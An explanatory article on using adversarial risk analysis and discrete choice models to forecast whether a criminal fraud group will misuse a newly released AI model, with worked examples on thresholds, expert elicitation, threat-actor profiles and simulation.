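# Forecasting what attackers and developers of AI systems will do with adversarial risk analysis and discrete choice models

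## What the method forecasts and the ideas it uses

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a method for forecasting what an opponent will do. The forecaster describes the decision as the opponent faces it, puts probabilities on what she doesn't know about his aims and beliefs, and works out how likely he is to choose each action. Statisticians developed the method for counterterrorism and corporate competition, but the opponent can be anyone with his own aims whose choice matters to the forecaster. Discrete choice models, which are formulas for the probability that someone picks each option from a finite list, are one way to calculate the probabilities of his actions.

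Before launching a model, an AI developer might ask whether a criminal group that already runs online fraud will try to misuse it within 90 days of its release. The developer needs a probability and an estimate of how much it would change under tighter safeguards.

### Why past frequencies can mislead

A natural starting point for a forecast is the base rate, or how often similar groups have done the same thing before. One source is an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber rules of its usage policy. But the figure covers only the accounts that Anthropic caught. The company also used the analysis to update its classifiers (automatic filters) and widen what it looks for, so next year's offenders will face different defences.

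Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raises a related difficulty. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them used Anthropic's Fable or Mythos classes of model, and that was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Safeguards may have deterred the other attackers, or older models may have been good enough for their purposes and soon will not be. The record fits both explanations, but they lead to different forecasts of whether attackers will use the next Fable model. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not a random sample.

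The frequency of past earthquakes is a good enough guide to future ones, because faults do not react to forecasts. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that an attacker who learns of a forecast can make it wrong by reacting to it. Suppose that a defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns of the ranking. He avoids the top two, where he expects the defender to be ready, and the bottom two, which look too hard. He carries out the third, so the ranking is wrong even if the experts knew their subject well.

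Secrecy does not cure the problem. Brown and Cox invent a set of past attacks of two types, A and B, in which some attackers are elite and the rest ordinary:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is easier than attack A for both kinds of attacker. In the bottom row, A appears four times as likely to succeed as B, but only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences push attackers towards B (a switch known as displacement), each group's success rate roughly doubles.

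The base rate may well be the best single number available when safeguards, attackers and their alternatives stay much the same from one release to the next. But it is a poor guide to the effect of a change, which is usually what the developer wants to know.

### Utility, probability and the score of a forecast

A *utility* is a number that expresses how much the opponent values an outcome. The scale is arbitrary, so the forecaster may fix two points on it. *Forecasting adversarial actions using judgment decomposition-recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2025) sets a successful action at 1 and a failed one at 0, which leaves the forecaster to find only the value of not acting. Suppose the fraud group values carrying on with its present tools at 0.4. *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* (Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues) explains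 such a number by a lottery. The group would be indifferent between its present tools and a gamble that has a 0.4 chance of success and otherwise fails. So 0.4 is also the group's *action threshold*, the lowest chance of success at which it would act.

*Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the group gives itself a 0.5 chance of success with the new model, the expected utility of trying is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. This is more than 0.4, so a group that maximises expected utility will try.

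The 0.5 here is a *subjective probability*, one party's degree of belief given what that party knows. The forecaster may hold a different one, for example 0.2 if she knows of safeguards that the group has not heard about. She uses the group's 0.5 to predict whether it will try, and her own 0.2 only to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

In practice she does not know that the group's threshold is 0.4, so she treats it as a *random utility*, a utility described by a probability distribution. Suppose she thinks all values between 0.2 and 0.7 are equally likely. The group will try if the true value is below 0.5, and three-fifths of her range is, so she forecasts a 0.6 probability that it will try. In discrete choice models, the same term can also mean that the chooser's own valuation varies because of bias, rules of thumb or mistakes in carrying out a choice. Gomez and colleagues distinguish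 the two senses. The distinction matters because better intelligence about the group can reduce the forecaster's uncertainty but not the variation in the group's own behavior.

Once the 90 days are over, the *Brier score* measures how good the forecast was. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the group tried and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the group tried and 0.36 if it did not. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than that.

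### Three ways to treat an opponent

According to a joke in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, classical risk analysis treats the opponent as Nature, which has no agenda, while classical game theory treats him as Mr. Spock, the relentlessly logical officer in *Star Trek*.

Classical risk analysis multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. It treats the attack as a chance event. If 12 of 40 comparable groups had tried a new model within 90 days, the forecast for the next group would be 0.3, whatever the developer had since done to its safeguards. A careful analyst would ask an expert to adjust the figure for the new safeguards, but the expert would then have to work out the group's reaction in her head. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary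 Methods*, compared several techniques on one example, the screening of shipping containers for radiological material, and found this a complex judgement, particularly because attackers adapt to defences.

Game theory models this reaction. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only his own. The standard version assumes that the players' utilities and beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. If the fraud group's 0.4 and 0.5 were common knowledge, game theory would predict that the group certainly tries, but that it certainly doesn't once safeguards cut its estimate of success to 0.35. John Harsanyi relaxed the assumption by letting each player have a private "type", but the probabilities of the types remain common knowledge. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis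 for Counterterrorism Modeling*, object that the players would still have to disclose what they believe about each other. Terrorists and fraudsters don't disclose those beliefs.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) adds further criticisms of game theory. Experiments in behavioural economics have repeatedly found that people do not play as the theory prescribes. A game may also have several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them, so one player may act on one equilibrium and the opponent on another. Following the theory's advice also tends to be expensive, because it prepares the defender for the most damaging thing the opponent could do, and many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating. Banks and colleagues grant that none of these criticisms is decisive and that game theorists have worked hard to address the weak points.

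In ARA, the forecaster takes one party's side and models the opponent's decision problem, as in game theory, but does not assume that she knows its details. With her range of 0.2 to 0.7 for the group's threshold, she forecasts a 0.6 probability of attack when the group rates its chances at 0.5, and 0.3 when safeguards lower that estimate to 0.35. Ríos Insua and colleagues give a fuller example in which the attacker's belief about his chances is also uncertain. In it, the probability of attack is 0.92 if the defender does nothing and 0.43 if she defends, a difference that a single base rate could not show.

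*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) proposed handling games with ordinary subjective probabilities. Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied with the usual defence of game theory, which is that this proposal throws away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He also thought that the theory can help a player form reasonable expectations about the others even when the players do not quite expect each other to be rational. The first point is good where its condition holds, for instance between two experienced bidders who know each other's business. It is much weaker when a developer faces a fraud group it knows little about.

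Harsanyi also asked where the forecaster would get the probabilities of the opponent's actions, and this objection is harder to dismiss. If the opponent is also trying to predict her, she must model his model of her, then his model of her model of him, and so on. Assuming common knowledge stops this regress. Rios and Rios Insua instead add levels for as long as they have information about them, then end with a distribution that expresses ignorance and test whether the answer is sensitive to it. This is more honest than assuming common knowledge, but the forecaster must still judge where to stop.

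Brown and Cox raise a problem that also applies to ARA. In one of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 0.3 chance of success, or plan B, with a 0.6 chance. A defender who knows only these numbers would expect him to choose B. But if he can first find out whether B would work, there is a 0.4 chance that he learns it would fail and switches to A. In that case, guarding only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defences between A and B saves 576,000. The attacker's probabilities depend on what he will learn before he acts, which the defender may be unable to guess. Brown and Cox therefore recommend that she plan for the worst case within a set of possible probabilities. ARA can include the attacker's research, but a forecaster who doesn't think of it will produce a distribution that looks more precise than is justified.

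### Outcomes, aims and ways of deciding

Banks and colleagues, following Merrick and Parnell, divide the forecaster's uncertainty into three parts and illustrate them with a sealed-bid auction in which Daphne and Apollo both want a first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. *Aleatory* uncertainty is about the outcome once both have made their choices. For example, if Daphne has not examined the book, she does not know whether it is torn or has notes by John Nash in the margins. Daphne's *epistemic* uncertainty is about what the book is worth to Apollo, how much money he has and how he rates his chances. Her uncertainty about how he arrives at a bid is what Banks and colleagues call *concept* uncertainty. He may be solving for an equilibrium, or he may just offer some fraction of what the book is worth to him.

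For the fraud group, the aleatory uncertainty is about whether an attempt would get past the safeguards. The developer can reduce it by testing the safeguards, but the results affect the forecast of an attempt only to the extent that they change what the group believes. The epistemic uncertainty is about the group's threshold and its estimate of success, and intelligence about the group helps reduce it.

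Forecasters most easily forget concept uncertainty, because it is convenient to assume that attackers maximise expected utility. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) gives a reason to take it seriously. An attacker in an unfamiliar network often has no usable probability of success in mind for the forecaster to estimate, and people choose differently when the odds are unknown than when they are merely unfavourable.

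One remedy is to also assign probabilities to the ways an opponent might decide. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a convoy commander who moves through a city while an insurgent leader reinforces one of the intersections next to her. He may choose the one most valuable to her, or he may expect her to anticipate that and go to the second best, and so reinforce that one instead. This is an example of level-k reasoning, which classes players by how many steps of "he thinks that I think" they take. The commander starts by treating both ways of deciding as equally likely, then revises her view at each intersection according to whether she finds less there than she expected. The remedy needs repeated encounters, and a forecast about the first 90 days of a new model may have none.

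### Where the method comes from

The idea of giving an opponent's moves ordinary subjective probabilities goes back to Kadane and Larkey in 1982. In the same year Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, argued for an asymmetric approach that advises one party on how to act rationally and describes realistically how the others will behave. Neither proposal gave forecasters much of a procedure for finding the probabilities. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema offered one for terrorist threats in 2002. They estimated the attacker's utilities and beliefs as single numbers and made the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximised expected utility would always take the best option.

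*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009), published in the Journal of the American Statistical Association, set out the general framework of adversarial risk analysis (ARA). In this framework the opponent is a maximiser, and the probabilities come from the forecaster's uncertainty about what he is maximising. Later work presented ARA as a way of questioning experts. The expert makes several simpler judgements about the opponent, and a formula combines them into a probability that he will act. This is called *decomposition and recomposition*, and it replaces a *direct forecast*, in which the expert gives that probability without modelling the opponent's decision.

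In a 2025 paper in the International Journal of Forecasting, Gomez and colleagues combined this procedure with discrete choice models and tried it on 96 people. They asked each participant for the opponent's action threshold and chance of success, then used the choice models to convert the two answers into a probability that the opponent would act.

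## Defining the question and eliciting the opponent's aims and beliefs

"Will the model be misused?" is a poor question to forecast. Somebody will certainly misuse any widely used model, so the answer is known in advance and gives the developer nothing to act on. A better-formed question is "Will Syria use chemical or biological weapons before January 2013?", which Ríos Insua and colleagues quote from a forecasting study in which nearly 30% of the questions involved adversaries. It names an actor, an act and a date, so events can prove a forecaster wrong.

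To turn the vague question into one of this kind, the developer has to settle who the opponent is, what else he could do, what he can see, how long he has and what evidence will determine the answer. It is worth asking people about the opponent's aims and beliefs only after that.

### Who the opponent is

The forecast depends heavily on whether the developer is worried about one known fraud group or any group like it. If 40 such groups exist and decide independently, each with a 0.05 chance of trying the new model, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.87.

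"Any group like it" also needs a definition. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The last column below is Zhang's profile of a five-person criminal group seeking money, which is close to what the developer has in mind.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Criminal group |
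|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Redefines what the field thinks possible | 3 of 5: builds workflows around models |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | 2 of 5: knows the concepts, can follow a protocol |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster | Institution of 100 or more | 2 of 5: a few people with an informal leader |
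| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | 3 of 4: purpose-built and self-controlled |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 3 of 5: $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | 2 of 5: a day to a week |

Assigning the tiers still takes judgement. Zhang describes this group as renting its infrastructure, but tier 3 is for actors who own and control theirs, so another reader might have chosen tier 1 or 2.

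Zhang designed the scheme for developers who test models before release, and compares it to the plans that medical researchers file before they see their data. A forecaster has the same reason to write the profile down early, because once the 90 days are over she may be tempted to decide that whoever turned up was, or wasn't, the opponent she meant.

Developers rarely write anything this specific. Zhang searched the safety policies that twelve of them had published by April 2026 for descriptions of the people who might use a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Magic, which builds coding models, came closest to a full profile. Its policy describes a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft's policy refers to "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" cyberattackers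 without defining either term. Two forecasters asked about a "low-skilled" attacker could therefore give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 just because they had different attackers in mind. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor for either kind of harm. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models have mostly published no such descriptions, although anyone can download these models and they cannot be recalled afterwards.

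Zhang chose the six attributes as capacities that help someone do harm with an AI system, so they leave out the opponent's aims. The criminal group's wish for money appears in the written description of the group but not in its six tiers. A group with the same skills and budget that wanted to embarrass the developer would get the same profile but behave quite differently, for instance by publicising a success that a fraudster would hide. The profile therefore helps the forecaster judge what the opponent could do, what resources he would need and how well he might expect it to go, but she has to find out separately what he wants.

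### His options, what he sees and how the question resolves

The list of options should include doing nothing and using another tool. Wang (2013), in *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that if a model assumes the attacker always attacks something, a defender with a large enough budget can steer him to any target she likes by protecting all the others. Similarly, strict safeguards on the new model may send the fraud group to an older model or an open-weight one, in which case the question would resolve as "no" even though the fraud continued.

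Lists drawn up by outsiders tend to have gaps. *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries* (John and Rosoff, 2014) reports that an employee of one animal rights group named kinds of campaign that a researcher studying the group had missed. Language models may help fill such gaps. *Anticipating Adversary Behavior in DevSecOps Scenarios through Large Language Models* (Marín Caballero, Betancourt Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses them to draft attack-defence trees, which are diagrams of an attacker's possible steps and the countermeasures to each. The forecaster would still have to remove any steps beyond this opponent's means.

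An opponent can react only to what he knows about. Wang separates fortified buildings, which attackers can inspect and plan around, from police patrols, which they can't observe in advance. Refusals and identity checks on an AI model are like the buildings, because anyone with a test account soon runs into them. Background monitoring is more like the patrols, so it may stop the fraud group without having deterred it from trying.

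The time window should match how fast the opponent works. Zhang cites records of 272 terrorism cases in the United States, about half of which took more than 95 days to plan. If groups worked at that speed and started on release day, about half would still be planning when a 90-day window closed, so an answer of "no" would often mean only that the attack had not happened yet. Cybercriminals may be quicker. In 2025 the median time between an intrusion and its detection was 14 days, though this excludes the intruder's preparations.

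A scorable version of the question might read: "Between 1 March and 29 May 2027, will this group use the new model for fraud, or try to? The answer is yes if, by 30 June, the developer has banned at least one account for attempted fraud in that period and attributed it to the group." This wording counts only the attempts that the developer detects and attributes to the group. If the chance of an attempt is 0.6 and the developer would detect and attribute half of all attempts, the forecast for this question should be 0.3. Better monitoring would raise that probability even if the group's intentions stayed the same. The forecaster can report both probabilities, or ask for a wider search for evidence, for example in police records and on criminal forums.

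### The action threshold

In *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists*, Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2010) hold that terrorists' preferences among actions depend on their values and beliefs. For a choice between trying and not trying, the values can be represented by one number and the beliefs by another.

The value to elicit is the group's action threshold, which equals its utility for not acting on a scale where success is 1 and failure is 0. The belief to elicit is the group's own estimate of its chance of success. An expert can bracket the threshold by judging whether the group would go ahead if its chance of success were one in two, one in three or one in five.

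Some experts will find it easier to think about money. Ríos Insua and colleagues describe an attacker by the cost of an attempt and the benefit of a success. Suppose a campaign with the new model would cost the fraud group $10,000 and bring in $50,000 if it worked. If the group cared only about its average profit and would otherwise earn nothing, it would break even at a 0.2 chance of success, since 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000. But the group's present tools earn it $10,000 over the same period, which it would have to give up. It therefore needs an expected $20,000 from the campaign, which raises the threshold to 0.4. If its bank or another developer shut down the present tools, the group would try the new model at any chance of success above 0.2.

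The expert will not know these sums exactly. If she puts the cost between $8,000 and $12,000 and the takings between $40,000 and $60,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.55. The ends of that range come from pairing the lowest cost with the highest takings and the highest cost with the lowest takings. Ríos Insua and colleagues point out that costlier attacks probably bring larger benefits, and if cost and takings rose strictly together, the range would shrink to between 0.37 and 0.45. Asking the expert how the two amounts are related, as well as how large each is, can therefore narrow the range.

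A cautious group also wants better odds than the money alone would justify, and a reckless one accepts worse. A more serious problem arises when the opponent would rather fail than not try. An activist who wants headlines, for example, may prefer a failed attempt that reaches the newspapers to no attempt. He will then act at any odds and has no threshold between 0 and 1, so the expert should check how the opponent ranks success, failure and no attempt before asking for a number.

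### The chance of success as he sees it

Brown and Cox stress that the opponent's estimate may differ from the defender's even when her experts are well trained and well calibrated. The fraud group may have read boasts on a forum about how easy it is to get past the model's safeguards, or it may remember the safeguards of the previous release. The defender therefore asks her experts what chance of success the group would give itself, and what it has seen that would lead it to that estimate.

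Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest that a forecaster who thinks the opponent has similar information start from her own estimate and add uncertainty around it. If her best guess at the group's estimate is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, she can treat all values from 0.33 to 0.67 as equally likely or use a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with both parameters set to 12.

The beta distribution is easy to update because its two parameters work like counts of successes and failures. If the group learns of ten attempts by others, of which two succeeded, the parameters rise from 12 and 12 to 14 and 20, and the mean falls from 0.5 to 14/34, or 0.41. The count should include only attempts that the group has heard about, not blocked attempts that appear only in the developer's private logs.

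### Inferring aims from rankings

A threshold is enough if the group has only one way to attack. If it has several, the forecaster also needs to know how it trades one aim against another. A common model scores each option from 0 to 1 on each aim, then adds up the scores, weighted by how much the opponent cares about each aim. The weights add up to 1.

Asking experts for the weights directly is slow, requires training and tends to produce weights that are more precise than anyone's knowledge supports. Experts may also not see what a weight implies. In Wang's example, an expert says that terrorists care a great deal about population density, without realising that Jersey City is denser than New York and would rise towards the top of the list of targets. The same expert would probably not rank Jersey City that high if asked about the cities directly.

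Wang and Bier (2013), in *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments*, therefore ask experts only to rank the options, and work back to the weights that would produce the rankings. Take an invented case with two ways of committing fraud. Option A scores 0.9 on payoff and 0.2 on safety from detection, and option B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If *w* is the weight on payoff, their utilities are:

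- A: 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*
- B: 0.4*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

A is better when 1.1*w* is greater than 0.6, which means *w* is above 0.545. If seven of ten experts rank A first, 70% of the probability should go to weights above 0.545 and 30% to weights below it.

Many distributions would satisfy this. *Probabilistic inversion* selects the one closest to a starting distribution, typically a flat one in which all weights are equally likely. The flat distribution has 45.5% of its probability above 0.545, so the forecaster multiplies that part by 0.70/0.455, or 1.54, and the rest by 0.30/0.545, or 0.55. This raises the average weight on payoff from 0.5 to 0.62.

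With more options, a computer does the same thing by repeated correction. *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion* (Neslo and Cooke, 2011) illustrates this with ten random sets of utilities, each starting with a probability of 0.1. Half of the imaginary respondents choose the first option from a list of three, but that option has the highest utility in only two of the ten sets, so the probability of each of those two rises to 0.25. The third option has the highest utility in five sets, but only 20% of respondents choose it, so the probability of each of those five falls to 0.04. Correcting for a second list of options partly undoes the first correction, so the computer alternates between the two until the probabilities fit both lists, which takes 17 rounds in this example.

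An analyst can then apply the weights to options that nobody ranked. Suppose a third kind of fraud, C, scores 0.7 on payoff and 0.5 on safety. It is the best of the three when *w* is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the adjusted distribution gives that range a probability of 0.11. This probability is less reliable than the 70%, because the experts revealed only which side of 0.545 they thought the weight was on. The spread of probability within each side comes entirely from the flat starting distribution. Rankings of more options would locate the weight more precisely.

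Wang and Bier also describe *Bayesian density estimation*, in which the forecaster counts her own starting view as equivalent to a chosen number of experts. If she chooses five, the share above 0.545 becomes (5 × 0.455 + 7)/15, or 0.62. The two methods also differ when experts fall into camps. Wang tried both on invented rankings of American cities by experts who disagreed about the importance of population density. Bayesian density estimation produced a distribution with a peak for each camp, while inversion put most of the probability between the camps. Two peaks represent expert opinion more accurately if each camp is large. With five experts, as in Wang's example, they may only reflect which experts were chosen.

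### Experts and stand-ins

Agreement among seven of ten experts does not establish a 70% chance. Neslo and Cooke developed their version for populations, such as members of the public valuing states of health, where the proportion describes the people who gave the rankings. Ten experts on a fraud group are all guessing about the same group, and they may be making the same mistake if they have read the same reports. If all ten had ranked A first, inversion would have assigned no probability to values below 0.545. A forecaster who gave her own flat prior the weight of five experts would still have assigned 18% to that range.

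Some errors in experts' rankings are easy to catch. Neslo and Cooke include certain pairs of options in two different lists and look for respondents who reverse their order. They also fit the weights to part of the rankings and check whether those weights predict the rest. These tests expose careless or confused experts, but a consistent expert who is wrong about the opponent will pass them.

Analysts would do better to ask the opponent directly, but as John and Rosoff note, most adversaries are unavailable or unwilling. *Modeling Values for Anti‐Terrorism Analysis* (Keeney, 2007) explains how to model a terrorist organisation's values by having experts answer questions in its place. *Comparative Analysis of Terrorists’ Objectives Hierarchies* works out the aims of al-Qaeda, ISIL and Hezbollah from their leaders' public statements and writings.

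Analysts can also question people who resemble the opponent. A project that Wang describes used graduate students who knew about terrorism and came from countries where support for it is relatively common. They ranked eight attack scenarios by how attractive each would be to a terrorist. For one student, Wang compares the results of the ranking method with those of direct questions about the weights. Both methods rated the same three scenarios least attractive, but two others rated high under the ranking method and much lower under direct questions. Nobody could check which result was right without access to a terrorist.

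John and Rosoff studied two animal rights groups that use civil disobedience, whose members could be asked about their aims. Research assistants built a model of each group's aims from published material only, and John and Rosoff compared it with a model based on the answers of one representative of the group. For the first group, the two models' ratings of four shared kinds of campaign had a correlation of 0.81, which is high but based on only four points. For the second, the correlation across seven campaigns was 0.58. Both models rated the same campaign highest, but there was little agreement on the other six. Even 0.58 probably overstates how well the assistant modelled the group, since the second representative supplied only his weights and attitudes to risk and used the assistant's list of campaigns and all the assistant's scores.

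The assistant gave too little weight to media attention for both groups. For the first group, the assistant gave it 18% of the weight, while the employee gave it 41%. Both representatives insisted that they valued publicity for its own sake, but the groups' websites focused on the animals. A forecaster who relies on an opponent's public statements should therefore allow a wide range of weights for any aim the opponent has reason to play down.

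## Calculating the opponent's choice when his aims are uncertain

Expert judgements give the forecaster a range for each unknown. She might conclude that the fraud group's action threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and that its estimate of its own chance of success lies between 0.2 and 0.6. She draws one value from each range, works out whether a group with those values would act, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which the group acts is her probability that it will act.

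How much the forecaster has to model depends on whether the opponent can see the defence before he decides. If he can, he only has to judge his own prospects. If he can't, he also has to guess what the defence is, and the forecaster has to predict what he will guess.

### When the opponent sees the defence

In a *sequential* game, the defender chooses a defence *d*, the opponent sees it and chooses an action *a*, and chance then determines the outcome *s*. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) recommends this form for cybersecurity. The form suits safeguards the opponent can see, such as refusals and identity checks.

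Let U(a, s) be the opponent's utility for an outcome and P(s | d, a) the probability he gives it. The forecaster knows neither for certain, so she treats both as random. The calculation has three steps:

- His expected utility from an action is Ψ(d, a) = Σₛ U(a, s) × P(s | d, a).
- His best action, A\*(d), is the one with the highest Ψ(d, a).
- The forecast is p(a | d) = Pr[A\*(d) = a].

In pseudocode, with each draw standing for one possible version of the opponent:

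```
count[d, a] = 0 for every defence d and action a
repeat N times:
    draw the opponent's utilities u(a, s) and beliefs p(s | d, a)
    for each defence d:
        for each action a:
            value[a] = sum over outcomes s of u(a, s) × p(s | d, a)
        best = the action with the highest value
        count[d, best] = count[d, best] + 1
forecast[d, a] = count[d, a] / N
```

When the only choice is whether to act, and an attempt either succeeds or fails, the chance that the opponent acts is the probability that his threshold is below his perceived chance of success. For the fraud group, this can be worked out by hand if all values within each range are equally likely and the two inputs are independent. The possible combinations form a square, with the group's estimate of success along the bottom, from 0.2 to 0.6, and its threshold up the side, from 0.3 to 0.7. The square's area is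 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The group acts wherever the threshold is below the estimate, which is a triangle in the bottom-right corner with two sides of 0.3. The triangle's area is 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.045, so the chance that the group acts is 0.045/0.16, or 28.1%.

If a new safeguard lowers the group's estimate to between 0.1 and 0.5, the sides of the triangle shrink to 0.2 and its area to 0.02, so the chance falls to 12.5%.

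A forecaster who used only the midpoints would compare an estimate of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.5 and conclude that the group will not act. With the safeguard, she would compare 0.3 with 0.5. She would forecast a probability of 0 that the group acts in both cases, so the safeguard would appear to have no deterrent effect.

*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which using midpoints leads to the wrong purchase. A company chooses among ten levels of protection, numbered 0 to 9, against a hacker who will see its choice. Each step up costs €50,000, and a successful attack would cost €7 million. If the company treats the hacker's appetite for risk as known, he attacks levels 0 to 7 but not 8 or 9, so level 8 is a better buy than level 9. Ekin and colleagues then treat every appetite from zero to twice the assumed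 value as equally likely. A hacker who thinks he has a 5% chance of success against level 8 would attack it if his appetite were in roughly the top 42% of that range. The expected loss at level 8 is therefore about 0.42 × 0.05 × €7 million, or nearly €150,000, which is three times the price of moving up to level 9. ARA recommends level 9, and still does when Ekin and colleagues make the hacker's beliefs much more uncertain.

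Simulation adds some noise of its own. With 10,000 draws, the answer to the fraud example would usually land within one percentage point of 28.1%. More draws would reduce this error without adding any information about the opponent, so a small simulation error doesn't show that the forecast is good. Ríos Insua and colleagues compare ARA with direct forecasting and take ARA's lower variance, about 0.00002 against 0.056, as a sign that it is more precise. However, the ARA figure measures only how much the answer varies between runs of 10,000 draws, while the other measures how widely an expert's direct forecast might range.

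### When the two inputs are related

Ríos Insua and colleagues consider it reasonable, in that comparison, to treat the threshold and the perceived chance of success as independent, but this is doubtful for a fraud group. A skilled group probably rates its chances highly but also earns well from its present tools and so demands better odds, which makes the two inputs rise together. A reckless group overrates its chances and accepts poor odds, so recklessness moves the inputs in opposite directions.

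The ranges stay the same in every row of this table:

| Relation between the inputs | Chance of action | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Rise together in lockstep | 0% | 0% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 14.1% | 6.3% |
| Unrelated | 28.1% | 12.5% |
| One rises exactly as the other falls | 37.5% | 25% |

When the inputs move in lockstep, the threshold is always 0.1 above the estimate, so the group never acts. The row for a correlation of 0.5 assumes that half of the draws are in lockstep and half are unrelated. Other patterns with the same correlation would give somewhat different figures. The relation between the inputs also affects how much the safeguard appears to achieve, since it lowers the forecast by 15.6 points if they are unrelated and by nothing if they move in lockstep.

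Few experts can estimate the correlation between the two numbers, so it is easier to ask them to describe two or three kinds of group, such as careful professionals and reckless amateurs, and to give both numbers for each. The simulation can then draw a kind of group and then its two numbers, so the numbers are correlated across draws.

### When neither side sees the other's choice

The developer can also run background monitoring, which the group has no way of checking in advance. Game theorists call such a game *simultaneous*, even if one side moves days before the other, because each has to choose without seeing what the other has done. The opponent now needs a probability Π(d) for each defence, and his expected utility becomes:

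Ψ(a) = Σ_d Π(d) × Σₛ U(a, s) × P(s | d, a)

Suppose the group believes that its chance of success is 0.6 without monitoring and 0.2 with it, and that it expects monitoring with probability *q*. It then rates its overall chance of success at 0.6 − 0.4*q*. If its threshold is still equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the chance that it acts is 0.75 − *q*, or zero if *q* is above 0.75.

To forecast *q*, the developer has to consider how the group sees her decision. Suppose monitoring costs $100,000, a successful attack would cost her $1 million, and she agrees with the group that an attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 without monitoring and 0.2 with it. Monitoring then saves her an expected $400,000 if the group tries, so it is worth its cost if the chance of an attempt is above 0.25. A group that has worked this out will try to estimate what chance of an attempt she expects, which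 depends on what she thinks the group thinks.

In level-k reasoning, a level-0 group follows habit, for example the base rate of 0.3 for similar groups. A group at any higher level assumes that the developer reasons one level below it, so a level-1 group assumes that she follows habit.

| Level of the group | What it expects | Chance of action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in particular | 30% |
| 1 | Monitoring of one release in five, as in the past | 55% |
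| 2 | Monitoring, because she expects a level-0 group | 0% |
| 3 | Monitoring, because she expects a level-1 group | 0% |
| 4 | No monitoring, because she expects a level-2 group | 75% |

Adding more levels does not produce a final answer here, because the later levels keep switching between 0% and 75%.

### Where to stop

Banks and colleagues report that studies find people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess, which is one reason to stop early. Each extra level also requires more judgements. For a level-1 opponent, the forecaster needs his utilities, his beliefs about outcomes and his beliefs about her choice. For a level-2 opponent, she derives his beliefs about her choice from what he thinks are her utilities, her beliefs about outcomes and her forecast of his action. This raises the number of inputs from three to five, and she is unlikely to know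 much about the new ones.

Rios and Rios Insua end the levels with a distribution that represents ignorance, and the monitoring example shows why they test it. Here ignorance could mean that every *q* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The group's estimate of success is then anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, as in the hand calculation, and the forecast is again 28.1%. This is barely above the 25% at which monitoring becomes worthwhile, so the choice depends on an assumption made to represent ignorance. She should look for evidence about what the group expects before relying on that assumption.

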